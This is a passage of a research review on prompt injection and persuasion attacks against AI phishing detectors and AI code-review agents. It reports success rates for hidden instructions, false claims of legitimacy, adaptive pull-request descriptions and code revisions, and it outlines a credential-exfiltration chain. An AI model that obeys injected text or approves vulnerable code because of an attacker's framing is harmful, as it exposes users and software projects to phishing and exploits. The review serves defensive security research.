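| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning (2025) | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
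| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% |

An attack counted as successful whenever the model failed to return "true", even if it refused or gave an answer that software couldn't read. The rates therefore overstate how often a model called a phishing page safe. One message asked the model to answer as a police dog. In a published response, the model wrote barking in the verdict field, but its explanation correctly identified the false domain. A program expecting "true" or "false" couldn't have read that answer, although an analyst would have understood it.

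False claims of an innocent purpose worked best. Text on the pages said they were research sites, training exercises, security demonstrations or design tests. With the short prompt, these pages succeeded 58.3 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3 percent against Grok 4 Fast. The models often gave such a statement more weight than the false domain and the copied login form. In one response, the model listed the page's assurances, including that it wasn't intended to collect personal data, as reasons for calling the page safe.

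The detailed prompt didn't help Grok 4 Fast against these claims, which succeeded 99.8 percent of the time with that prompt. Telling a model to examine more evidence may not help if it accepts the attacker's explanation of that evidence.

Other messages gave the model a role that would make it less careful, such as an elderly person who knows little about computers. With the short prompt, these succeeded 35.6 percent of the time against GPT-5. Requests for extremely long answers or answers in an unusual encoding succeeded 42.8 percent of the time, often because the answer no longer had the required format. These requests are the closest test of the idea behind the Gmail email, although they lengthened the answer and not necessarily the reasoning. Some messages asked for forbidden material so that the model would refuse the whole task. These succeeded 15.9 percent of the time against GPT-5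 and 84.4 percent against Llama 4 Maverick.

Injections generally worked better in parts of the page that visitors don't see. With the short prompt, messages in scripts and comments succeeded 98.6 percent of the time against Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 63.2 percent for visible messages. GPT-5 was fairly resistant to visible messages, which succeeded 5.2 percent of the time.

Injections can also work when the model sees only a screenshot. Koide and colleagues wrote injections in nearly the same colour as the background and gave models screenshots of 40 such pages. When they asked whether a page requested login details, the attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 25 percent against Llama 4 Maverick. When the models had to name the brand on the page, the rates were 12.5 and 2.5 percent. The researchers warn that models with better vision may recognise more phishing pages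 but also read more of the faint text.

Even a web address can hold an injection. The researchers put short messages into 200 addresses and left the pages unaltered. The messages caused GPT-5 with the short prompt to fail in 40 cases. All 40 contained a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and GPT-5 refused to help. Grok 4 Fast failed in 33.5 percent of cases, mainly because the cloud service's content filter flagged the phrase as a jailbreak and returned an error. Gemma 3 27B identified the injections and classified every page correctly.

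These experiments probably understate what a determined attacker could do to the same models, because the researchers did not revise their messages in response to the models' answers. But all four models date from 2025, and resistance to injection has improved since then. The results are better evidence of which techniques work than of how often they would work on a current model.

The researchers also searched urlscan.io, a service that records the contents of websites, for malicious pages containing typical injection phrases. They found no clear cases on phishing sites, but a search for known phrases would miss dilution and most false claims. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a different kind of scam page with hidden prompts designed to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

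### What the parts of InjectDefuser do

InjectDefuser has three parts. The first is a hardened prompt that marks where the website's content begins and ends and tells the model not to trust it. The second retrieves the genuine domain names of known brands from a maintained list. An attacker can write that a page is a Microsoft training exercise but can't add its address to that list. The third part checks the model's answer against the required format, repairs small errors, and treats serious ones as a possible sign of manipulation.

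Koide and colleagues tested these parts only together because they considered partial versions unrealistic. The results for each attack technique don't separate the parts' effects either. For false claims of innocence, the attack success rate against GPT-5 fell from 58.3 to 0.3 percent, which either the hardened prompt or the domain list could explain. The format check should matter most when the model recognises the phishing page but returns a malformed answer. An operator who wants to know whether the domain list is worth keeping current will have to test it separately.

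With GPT-5, InjectDefuser let attacks succeed on 8.9 percent of the real pages, compared with 0.3 percent of the imitations. The researchers used only three of their five techniques on the real pages, but that doesn't explain the gap, because each of the three had succeeded at most 1 percent of the time against GPT-5 on the imitations. Real phishing pages vary more, and the 25 sites impersonated a wider range of brands, some of which may have been missing from the list. But the other three models did no worse on the real pages, so the cause remains unclear.

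A defence can also reduce missed attacks by making the model more suspicious of everything. The researchers checked for this with 250 legitimate but little-visited websites. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 wrongly called 1.2 percent of them phishing, Llama 4 Maverick 3.6 percent and Grok 4 Fast 4.4 percent, all fairly close to their rates with the short prompt. Gemma 3 27B's rate rose from 6.5 to 25.2 percent, so some of its apparent resistance to injection came with lower accuracy on legitimate sites. If those rates applied to 900 harmless reported emails, Gemma's false alarms would increase from about 59 to about 227.

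The defence adds little overhead. With GPT-5, it accounted for about 3 of the 14.65 seconds needed per website, not counting any extra time the model itself took, and added at least 573 tokens to the input.

### An experiment on phishing emails

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on the text of phishing emails. They started with 200 emails that all three models had classified correctly. GPT-4o rewrote these in polished business language without changing their requests, which left 189 usable emails.

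The researchers then tested each of the 189 emails with six injections separately, for a total of 1,134 tests. One injection introduced a new task, and another was presented as a message from the model's administrator. The others were claims that the email was part of a legitimate transaction, that it was definitely legitimate, that earlier warning signs were false alarms, and that security systems had verified the source. All six also included the verdict the attacker wanted.

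| Model and year of release | Rewritten emails missed, no injection | Rewritten emails missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 8 of 189 (4.2%) | 13 of 1,134 (1.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | 24 of 189 (12.7%) | 33 of 1,134 (2.9%) |
| Grok-3, 2025 | 0 of 189 (0%) | 18 of 1,134 (1.6%) |

The injections seem to have made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 better at catching phishing emails. If Claude had missed the emails with injections as often as those without, it would have made about 144 mistakes instead of 33. The crude commands may have alerted the models to emails whose polished language would otherwise have let them pass. Grok-3 did slightly worse with the injections.

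In a separate test, the researchers added only the announcement of a new task to 1,000 otherwise unaltered phishing emails. Grok-3 missed 12.3 percent, GPT-4o 4.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3 percent. Some of these misses probably had nothing to do with the injection, because the models' accuracy on the balanced collection that supplied the emails was already below 100 percent, at 88, 95 and 94 percent respectively.

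These rates are far lower than those for phishing websites, but they don't show that email is safer. Hasan and colleagues excluded answers they couldn't extract a clear verdict from, whereas Koide and colleagues counted such answers as successful attacks. The studies also used different models and worded their injections differently. The most successful website messages offered an innocent explanation for the page, while every email injection told the model which answer to give.

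Neither experiment tested dilution. All 25 website messages and all six email injections contained an instruction or a claim, and none simply added a newsletter or a story. So dilution, the technique that email-security companies report most often, has the least published evidence about its effect on language models.

### Is a hidden instruction a sign of phishing?

An honest sender has almost no reason to hide a message for a security tool in an email. A prompt injection might therefore help the defender, because an agent that notices it has strong evidence that the email is malicious.

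Treating an injection as evidence of phishing works well against explicit commands. Sublime's detection engine treated the false browser data as one of the main signs that the shared-document email was malicious, and the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that an explicit command can make a phishing email easier to catch. But a model has to notice the injection first. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 explicitly identified an injection in its reasons for 871 pages, Grok 4 Fast for 734, Gemma 3 27B for 99 and Llama 4 Maverick for only 3.

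The rest of the system must also respond sensibly to a detected injection. GPT-5 refused to judge the 40 pages whose addresses contained the stock phrase, and the experiment counted every refusal as a success for the attacker. If the harness had treated a missing verdict as suspicious, all 40 attacks would have failed. Koide and colleagues point out that this rule would also flag legitimate content whenever the service failed for an unrelated reason.

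A claim that an email or web page is part of a security exercise or research project is hard to use as a sign of phishing, because some of these claims are true. Companies send their employees simulated phishing emails, and universities build imitation login pages for research. An agent can't tell a real exercise from a false one by reading the page, but it could by checking the organisation's own records of its exercises.

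Looking for instructions doesn't help against dilution, because it doesn't use any. An agent could look for hidden text instead. Cisco Talos found hidden content much more often in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail, but legitimate senders also hide content. Marketing emails contain invisible tracking images, and many emails include separate layouts for phones and computers but display only one.

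Hidden content can be much more common in phishing emails than in harmless ones and still be a poor reason to condemn an email. In an invented example, employees report 100 phishing emails and 900 harmless ones, and hidden content appears in 60 percent of the phishing emails and 20 percent of the harmless ones. An agent that flagged every email with hidden content would flag 60 phishing emails and 180 harmless ones, so three quarters of the emails it flagged would be harmless.

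Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before the email reaches the model, which avoids having to interpret it. This would have removed the Adidas small print, but not the copied customer-support conversation in the shared-document email, which was visible to anyone who scrolled past the blank space. Faint text is also difficult to classify, because a filter needs a contrast threshold below which text counts as invisible.

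Legitimate mail can also quote an injection. Scholten and Filar's article reproduces the false browser data in full, so a newsletter that reprinted it would contain the same words as the attack. An employee who forwards a suspicious email to a colleague in security also passes on any injection in it. Nobody seems to have measured how often legitimate mail contains injections, but it is probably most common among the people who handle phishing reports. An attacker could exploit a rule that flagged every such email as phishing. Many companies' systems copy customers' form entries into automatic notifications, so an injection typed into a form could make the company's own message look like phishing.

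## Pull requests written to win a favourable review

False claims can mislead a code-review agent much as they mislead a phishing-analysis agent. An attacker who wants a project to merge vulnerable code can submit it with a title, description and comments that make it look safe and necessary, without giving the agent any commands.

### The framing effect

People often judge the same facts differently when the facts are presented differently, which psychologists call the framing effect. For example, patients find an operation more attractive when told that 90 percent of people survive it than when told that 10 percent die.

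Alexopoulos and colleagues tested whether language models show a similar effect when they look for vulnerabilities. They took 250 pairs of files from open-source projects. Each pair held a file with a known vulnerability and the developers' fixed version, which in most cases changed five lines or fewer. Three of the vulnerable files contained only an error message, which left 497 files.

Six models examined each of 497 files with five versions of the prompt, for a total of 14,910 queries. One version was neutral, and the other four either suggested or asserted that the file was either vulnerable or secure. The assertions named the type of vulnerability the file supposedly did or didn't contain. The table compares the neutral prompt with the assertion that the file was secure.

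| Model and year | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | After claim of safety | Fixed files flagged: neutral | After claim of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2024 | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, 2024 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
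| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 96.8 percent of the fixed files as vulnerable, so it was hardly distinguishing them from the vulnerable files even without the claim of safety. The claim changed how often it called any file vulnerable, from nearly always to almost never, so its drop in detections shows little loss of ability to find vulnerabilities. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, and its fall of 6.9 points was not statistically significant.

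The researchers also checked whether the models gave the right reason when they flagged a vulnerable file. Opus 4.5 identified the actual vulnerability in 54.0 percent of these cases with the neutral prompt and in 61.5 percent after the claim of safety. Multiplying by the share of files it flagged gives the share of vulnerabilities it really found:

0.957 × 0.540 ≈ 52 percent with the neutral prompt,

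0.888 × 0.615 ≈ 55 percent after the claim of safety.

The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives about 41 and 44 percent. Most of the correct verdicts that these two models lost after the claim of safety had therefore been right for the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, correctly identified only 8 of the 247 vulnerabilities after the claim.

A milder suggestion that the code was secure lowered Haiku's rate to 14.6 percent and GPT-4o-mini's to 74.1 percent, but the other four models' rates fell by less than two points each. Suggesting that the code was vulnerable made little difference to most models, since they already flagged almost everything. In a manual check of 240 flags on fixed files, a quarter pointed to a real bug other than the one the developers had fixed, and for Opus 4.5 more than half did.

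In this experiment, the claim of safety was in the operator's prompt. An outsider normally can't write that prompt, so an attacker has to make the same claim through PR metadata and code comments.

### Old vulnerabilities in new pull requests

The easiest way for an attacker to add a vulnerability to a project is to reverse an earlier fix. The project's public history shows which lines the fix changed, and a working exploit may already exist. Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 33 fixed vulnerabilities from 20 projects that use AI reviewers, including strapi, and wrote pull requests that reversed the fixes. Reusing old vulnerabilities should favour the reviewer, which can search the same history and learn why the developers made the original change.

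The researchers tested 17 of the vulnerabilities on Claude Code, using each project's own review prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. They tested the other 16 on CodeRabbit, using private copies of the repositories. Claude Code had its usual access to files, history and web search, but they didn't let it execute code. Two researchers classified each review as an approval, a rejection or unclear, and kept the stricter label when they disagreed.

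When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 pull requests it reviewed, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The one change that Claude Code accepted affects only a configuration that the project advises against. CodeRabbit accepted three changes because of a fault in its own software, which the researchers reported to the company without publishing the details. When they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes in each of five repeats.

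The researchers first tried to persuade the reviewers with three fixed templates. One claimed that an expert had written the code, another claimed that the code was correct, and the third misdescribed the change. They tested all eight combinations of the templates, including none, on each vulnerability, for a total of 264 tests. The templates turned a rejection of the bland version into an approval in only one case, and all five repeats of that review ended in rejection.

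Templates could also lead a reviewer to reject a change. Claude Code rejected the one change it had accepted from the start when the description claimed to add a protection, because it detected that the code removed that protection. In another project, Claude Code wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments." The reviewers also detected changes that broke a project's written security policy.

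The researchers then had a language model write a description for each change, with reasons drawn from the code. If the reviewer rejected the pull request, the model revised the description to answer the objections and tried again on a private copy of the project. The attack ended at the first approval or after ten revisions. In a real attack, the project's own reviewer would see only the final version.

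| Pull requests accepted | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Bland description | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| First persuasive description | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| Within two revisions | 13 of 17 | 10 of 16 |
| Within ten revisions | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Code approved the pull requests after at most four revisions. Each revision cost the attacker less than $2 on average, so an attack that used all ten should cost about $20.

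A model can give different verdicts on the same text, so a pull request approved on a private copy may be rejected in the real project. The researchers therefore had every successful pull request reviewed five more times. The approvals held in 76 percent of the repeats with Claude Code and 66 percent with CodeRabbit. The overall result of 32 successes in 33 cases therefore applies to attempts on a private copy. The repeats suggest that a single submission to the real reviewer would succeed about 76 percent of the time against Claude Code and, counting the one failure, about 62 percent against CodeRabbit. An attacker could probably raise these rates by repeating the private review and submitting only a version that passes every time.

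Refinement also gives the attacker more reviews, and so more chances to pass by luck. To measure this, the researchers resubmitted each rejected bland pull request ten times. Claude Code accepted 4 percent of these and CodeRabbit 8 percent. For each of the 17 cases where the first persuasive description failed but a revision succeeded, the researchers also wrote ten new descriptions without using the reviewer's objections. At least one of the ten passed in 7 of the 17 cases, but none of the accepted descriptions passed all five repeat reviews. The reviewer's objections evidently helped the attacker much more than extra attempts alone.

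### Arguments that the reviewers accepted

The persuasive descriptions were much more specific than the templates. For strapi, the attacker's model wrote a formal proof that a bypass of the project's access rules was impossible. The proof relied on the fact that adding a condition to a search can only shrink the results, but it also assumed that the search already respected the user's permissions, which the deleted code was meant to guarantee. Claude Code rated the security of the change 10 out of 10.

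In a database tool called whodb, the pull request description argued that a faulty security check was worse than none because it gave users false confidence. In the AI application cherry-studio, the description dismissed the deleted protection as security theatre. The reviewers agreed both times. Honest developers make similar arguments, and a protection can be useless, so a reviewer can only tell whether the argument is right by working through the code.

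An explicit warning in the project's history didn't prevent the attack either. The shakapacker developers had labelled their original fix a critical security fix. Claude Code rejected the first attempt to undo it, but accepted the fourth revision, which presented the change as repairing something the fix had broken.

CodeRabbit also helped the attacker by including in its review comments the search commands it ran to check the code. In one case, it searched for a function that makes text safe to display. The code never called that function, but the attacker had added a code comment containing its name. The search matched the comment, because a plain text search can't distinguish code that runs from a comment that mentions it, and CodeRabbit then approved the change.

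CodeRabbit stopped the attack only in pgadmin4, a tool for managing databases. The attacker tried to restore a call to `eval()`, which executes text as code, on input that a user could influence. CodeRabbit flagged the call in every review, regardless of the pull request's description, and the attacker gave up after ten revisions. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the product's simpler reasoning. A reviewer that flags every call of a dangerous function is hard to persuade, although it will also flag some harmless calls.

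### Removing the attacker's text

If the text causes the wrong verdict, removing it before the review should restore the right one. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the successful pull requests by removing different parts of it. The counts below include a few unclear verdicts.

| Text removed before the review | Still accepted by Claude Code | Still accepted by CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
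| None | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and code comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description, commit message and code comments | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

Removing the description was enough for Claude Code to detect 12 of the 17 attacks. CodeRabbit detected only 4 of its 15 after the same change. It usually detected the others when the researchers also removed either the commit message or the comments, but one attack still succeeded with only the comments left, and a different one with only the commit message left. To protect CodeRabbit this way, an operator would therefore have to remove all three.

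Only four pull requests passed with no text. The same four had passed with a bland description, because of the inadvisable configuration and the fault in CodeRabbit. Removing the text therefore reversed every acceptance that the researchers could attribute to persuasion.

They tested removing the text only on attacks, and didn't measure how many more mistaken objections the reviewers would raise to honest pull requests without it. Removing the text also doesn't help against an attacker who changes the code.

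### Repairing the complaint and keeping the vulnerability

A rejected pull request usually comes back with an explanation of what is wrong, which an honest contributor uses to fix the problem. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who fixes only what the reviewer flagged.

One example is SEND, a package that delivers files over the web. The attacker's version contained a faulty check that let visitors read files in neighbouring directories. The reviewer found the fault and asked for a stricter check, which the attacker added. The reviewer then confirmed with its own tests that requests for neighbouring directories failed, and approved the pull request. But the code still followed symbolic links, which are entries in one directory that point to a file somewhere else, so a link inside the permitted directory could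 expose a file outside it.

The researchers collected 159 published vulnerabilities from 132 repositories in eight programming languages. Each vulnerability came with an exploit, a program that demonstrates it. The exploits were needed because an attacker who keeps editing the code may fix the vulnerability by accident. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and an exploit still worked on the approved version. When a revision blocked the original exploit, a separate agent looked for another way to trigger the same vulnerability. This agent had to show that its new exploit failed against the developers' historical fix.

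Claude Code with Sonnet 5 (2026) was the attacker and could check its work with the original exploit. The reviewers were Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 (2026). Unlike the Claude Code reviewer in the experiment on old vulnerabilities, they could run the code. Each method had up to five reviews per vulnerability. For comparison, the researchers also ran attacks that changed only text, including the refined descriptions from Alexopoulos and colleagues.

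| What the attacker changed | Successes against Sonnet 5 | Successes against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, in response to reviews | 33 of 159 (20.8%) | 25 of 159 (15.7%) |
| Title and description, in response to reviews | 13 of 159 (8.2%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Description, in five separate attempts | 7 of 159 (4.4%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Code comments, in response to reviews | 2 of 159 (1.3%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |

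Code revision clearly beat the other methods with both reviewers, and it mostly succeeded on different vulnerabilities. Against Sonnet 5, it succeeded on 33 of the 159 vulnerabilities, including 27 where every text attack failed. The text attacks succeeded on 12 where code revision failed, so an attacker who tried all four methods would have succeeded on 45.

Sonnet 5 approved 10 of the 33 on the first submission, with a neutral description, because it missed the vulnerability. It approved the other 23 because the attacker used feedback to revise the submissions.

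Codex with GPT-5.5 usually refused to play the attacker, so the researchers used Sonnet 5 instead. When Sonnet 5 refused, they repeated the request in a new session and didn't count the refusal as one of the five rounds. They had also enrolled in the vendors' programmes for security researchers and told the model that its task was research. A criminal might meet more refusals with the same model, or use an open model that refuses less.

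#### How much the reviewer should explain

Gong and colleagues repeated the attack on Sonnet 5 with less feedback to see which part of it helped. When the attacker learned only whether the reviewer had approved, it succeeded on 19 of the 159. It succeeded on 25 when it also learned which lines the reviewer had objected to, and on 33 when it received the full explanation. Neither increase was statistically significant by itself, but the overall increase from 19 to 33 was.

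Gong and colleagues recommend that reviewers explain ordinary problems in full, but withhold locations and explanations once a security problem appears. This would make honest contributors' work harder. In an experiment they cite, coding agents repaired 8 percent of rejected patches without an explanation and 21 percent with one. Secrecy is also of little use if the attacker can run the same reviewer on a private copy and read everything it writes.

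#### Code and persuasion together

Each attack in the table used a single method. An attacker that could change the code, rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer's comments succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 70 of the 159 vulnerabilities, or 44.0 percent. Changing the code alone succeeded on 33. Also rewriting the description raised that to 41, and replying to comments instead raised it to 36, but neither increase was significant.

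A case from a library called collection shows why combining code changes with a false explanation works. The code had two routes by which an outsider could tamper with the program's objects. The attacker closed one and wrote that the fix protected the other as well. The reviewer had found the open route when it saw only the code changes, but when it also saw the explanation, it approved the change without checking whether the fix covered both routes.

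The attacker with more options failed on 13 vulnerabilities where code revision alone had succeeded. Extra options shouldn't make an attack harder, so at least some of these failures are probably due to chance. The researchers ran each attack only once per vulnerability, so small differences between methods may not recur in a repeat experiment.

#### Stricter reviewers

Gong and colleagues then tried stronger reviews on the 33 vulnerabilities where code revision had beaten Sonnet 5. The attacker again had full feedback and five rounds. Every reviewer in the table used Sonnet 5 except one, which used Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026.

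| Reviewer | Attacks stopped | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0 of 33 | $12 |
| Ordinary review with Fable 5.1 | 18 of 33 | $96 |
| Must run a static analyser and resolve its warnings | 20 of 33 | $50 |
| Must inspect the whole change again in every round | 22 of 33 | $53 |
| Must check that the underlying cause is gone | 23 of 33 | $52 |
| Receives the exploit and must run it | 29 of 33 | $73 |

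Asking reviewers to check the underlying cause stopped three more attacks than the static analyser did (a program that looks for faults in code without running it) and cost about $2 more. These reviewers also approved all the developers' genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities.

The table probably overstates how much the stricter reviewers improve on the ordinary review. The ordinary review scored zero because the researchers chose the 33 cases in which it had failed, and they didn't run it again. If they had, it might have stopped some of the attacks by chance. Comparing the stricter reviewers with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with the ordinary review.

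In the msgpackr package, a careful review failed because the reviewer that looked for the underlying cause misidentified it. It checked whether an attacker could modify shared objects, but the real vulnerability was a function that called itself until the program crashed. In url-parse, the reviewer had the exploit and noticed that the same behaviour occurred with several types of web address, but it accepted a fix that covered only HTTP. Operators usually won't have an exploit for a vulnerability that nobody has reported yet, so 29 out of 33 is closer to an upper limit than to what they should expect.

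### The dispute over comments and context

According to Liu and Gao (2026) in *Trusting the Tool*, Scott Thornton (2026) found in *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* that adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. But Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report in *ALIBI* that false claims of safety in comments can lead language models to overlook vulnerabilities.

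A test with 100 samples can miss an effect that an attacker would value. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing verdicts on the same samples, considers only the verdicts that changed. Suppose that comments hid five vulnerabilities out of 100 and exposed none that the model had missed before. The probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance is

2 × (1/2)^5 ≈ 0.06,

which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researcher would have to report no significant effect, yet the attacker would have five vulnerabilities that a comment can hide. Thornton's result is good evidence against a large effect of comments on the models he tested, but it can't rule out a small one.

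#### Forged authors and passing checks

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found large effects from other kinds of text. They kept the code fixed and changed its stated author, how the prompt described the task, or the reported result of an earlier security check. All eight models responded to at least some of these changes, and most strongly to the description of the task.

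They then simulated a code scanner and attacked it with pull request metadata. The pull request appeared to come from a well-known maintainer, its description mentioned the cost of false alarms, and its commit message listed security checks that the code had supposedly passed. The attacker wrote this text once and never saw the scanner's answers. The table gives the share of previously detected vulnerabilities that each model then called safe, with and without an explicit warning in the scanner's instructions that the metadata might be misleading.

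| Model and year | Attack | Attack with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 2024 | 97.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, 2025 | 92.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next, 2026 | 88.7% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3, 2025 | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | 33.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | 15.8% | 24.6% |

The warning helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 a great deal, but most of the open models were still easy to fool, and it may have made Claude perform worse. The original detections came from reviews without any metadata, so these rates may partly reflect the effect of adding any metadata, even honest metadata.

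As in the experiment on framing, the models mostly changed how readily they flagged code and did not get better at telling good code from bad. In the tests that varied a single cue, each percentage point of change in detected vulnerabilities came with a change of about 0.99 points in false alarms, so warnings that code was suspect raised both by about the same amount.

Vulnerabilities with an obvious signature were harder to hide. Changing the supposed author shifted detection by an average of 8.6 points for vulnerabilities a model can recognise from a familiar pattern, and by 17.0 points for those that require reasoning about what the program does. This fits the attack's failure against pgadmin4, where CodeRabbit only had to recognise a call to a dangerous function.

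#### Reassurance and alarm

The result of an earlier security check is relevant evidence, so a reviewer might reasonably consider it, but this can be a problem when the result is false. Liu and Gao studied this by giving models single functions written in C or C++, along with notes from a static analyser. Some notes were true. Others wrongly described a missing safety check as present, or an existing one as missing. A careful reader could refute the false notes from the function itself.

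False assurances did more harm than false warnings. In 2026 tests, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the vulnerabilities with true notes but only 64 percent with false assurances about the same operations, and four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 points. False warnings about fixed code did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations tested, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67 to 79 percent. Liu and Gao suggest that a warning makes the model look for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking.

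Their data support this explanation fairly well. In its ordinary answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of false warnings but only 28 percent of false assurances. When the researchers asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79 percent of the false claims in the warnings and 76 percent of those in the assurances. It could therefore detect most of the false assurances, but usually didn't check them unless asked.

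Instructions to be sceptical were unreliable. Rewording assurances as claims for the model to verify raised detection from 64 to 82 percent in one set of functions, but a repeat on new functions gave a much smaller gain, which was not significant. Checking the claims in a separate step and showing the model which ones had failed worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent on functions set aside for a final test. The gain for the December 2025 version of Alibaba's qwen-plus was half as large and could have been due to chance.

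The false notes in this study came from a tool the operator had installed, which a model may have more reason to trust than a stranger's description. But the attacker in Shahriar et al. listed passed checks in a commit message, and a reviewer may trust that list to a similar degree. An agent can avoid this mistake if the harness takes check results directly from the tool that produced them.

#### Why the results differ

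Adapting the text to feedback accounts for only part of the difference between attacks that succeed and those that fail. The best evidence for its effect comes from the 33 reintroduced vulnerabilities, where the text changed but the reviewers and the code stayed the same. Templates produced no lasting success, while refined descriptions passed in 32 cases. But the first persuasive descriptions had already passed in 15 cases, before the attacker used any feedback, so much of their advantage over templates came from arguments about the particular code. Fixed text can also be enough against a weaker reviewer, since Shahriar and colleagues used the same approach on every model and fooled some of them almost every time.

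The choice of model matters. The same metadata hid 97.2 percent of detected vulnerabilities from Llama 3.3 and 15.8 percent from Claude Sonnet 4.6. As with injected commands, though, newer models aren't always more resistant. Qwen3 Coder Next, released in 2026, did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another 2026 model, lost 19 points to false assurances in Liu and Gao's tests.

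The reviewer's task may matter as much, because a model that sees only one function can't check how the rest of the program uses it and has to take more on trust. An agent with the whole repository can search for evidence, and one that can run code can test a claim. Access to evidence isn't enough on its own, since Liu and Gao's models often ignored the refutation even when it was in their input.

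All three explanations could apply to the largest discrepancy in this literature. Refined descriptions worked against Claude Code on all 17 vulnerabilities in Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment, but Gong and colleagues' version of the same attack succeeded on only 13 of 159 with Sonnet 5 and 2 of 159 with GPT-5.5. Gong and colleagues' shorter limit of five reviews can't be the main reason, because all 17 of the earlier successes would have fitted within it. They also used newer models that could run code, and told the reviewer to inspect every changed part independently. The two experiments used different vulnerabilities, and the later attacker rewrote only the title and description, while the earlier one could also change commit messages and comments.

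Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, for example by giving Sonnet 5 the original 33 pull requests with and without permission to run code, so an operator can't tell how much of the improvement would remain with a different model or a reviewer that only reads the code. The experiment with the newer reviewers also gives little reason to rely on their resistance to persuasion alone, since Sonnet 5 approved exploitable code for 70 of the 159 vulnerabilities once the attacker could change the code as well as the text.

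## Review agents induced to leak credentials or change code

In action hijacking, an attacker gets the agent itself to do the damage, using the tools and credentials its operator gave it. By contrast, an attacker who persuades a review agent to approve vulnerable code still needs the project to merge it. Most published cases of action hijacking involve agents in GitHub workflows. Some review pull requests, and others triage issues by sorting and labelling new bug reports and requests. Projects often use the same products for both jobs, and the attacks work the same way.

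### The links in the chain

1. An outsider writes in a field, such as the title of a pull request or the description of an issue.
2. An event starts the agent, such as the opening of that pull request.
3. The harness puts the field into the model's prompt.
4. The model follows the attacker's text and uses a tool, for example to run a command that lists the credentials on the runner.
5. The result leaves the runner in a comment, a commit, a log or a web request, and the attacker collects it.

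If the attacker wants to change the project's code, the commit or pull request in the last step is the goal.

An operator has to break only one link, but has to break it completely.

| Link | Precaution that would break it | How the precaution can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider writes in a field | Let only project members open issues and pull requests | The attacker takes over a member's account |
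| An event starts the agent | Require write access or a maintainer's approval | The permission check has a flaw, or the maintainer can't see hidden text |
| The field enters the prompt | Leave the field out or remove hidden text | The agent fetches the same text later with a tool |
| The model uses a tool | Remove unneeded tools and keep credentials off the runner | A permitted tool reaches the credentials by another route |
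| The result leaves | Restrict comments, commits, logs and web requests, and scan them for credentials | The agent disguises the credential or uses a permitted channel |

Apart from the stolen account, researchers have demonstrated every failure in the last column.

GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default, which acts on the fourth link but doesn't protect an agent that starts when somebody opens an issue. An issue doesn't come from a fork, so the workflow can use the project's secrets even if a stranger wrote the issue.

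### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

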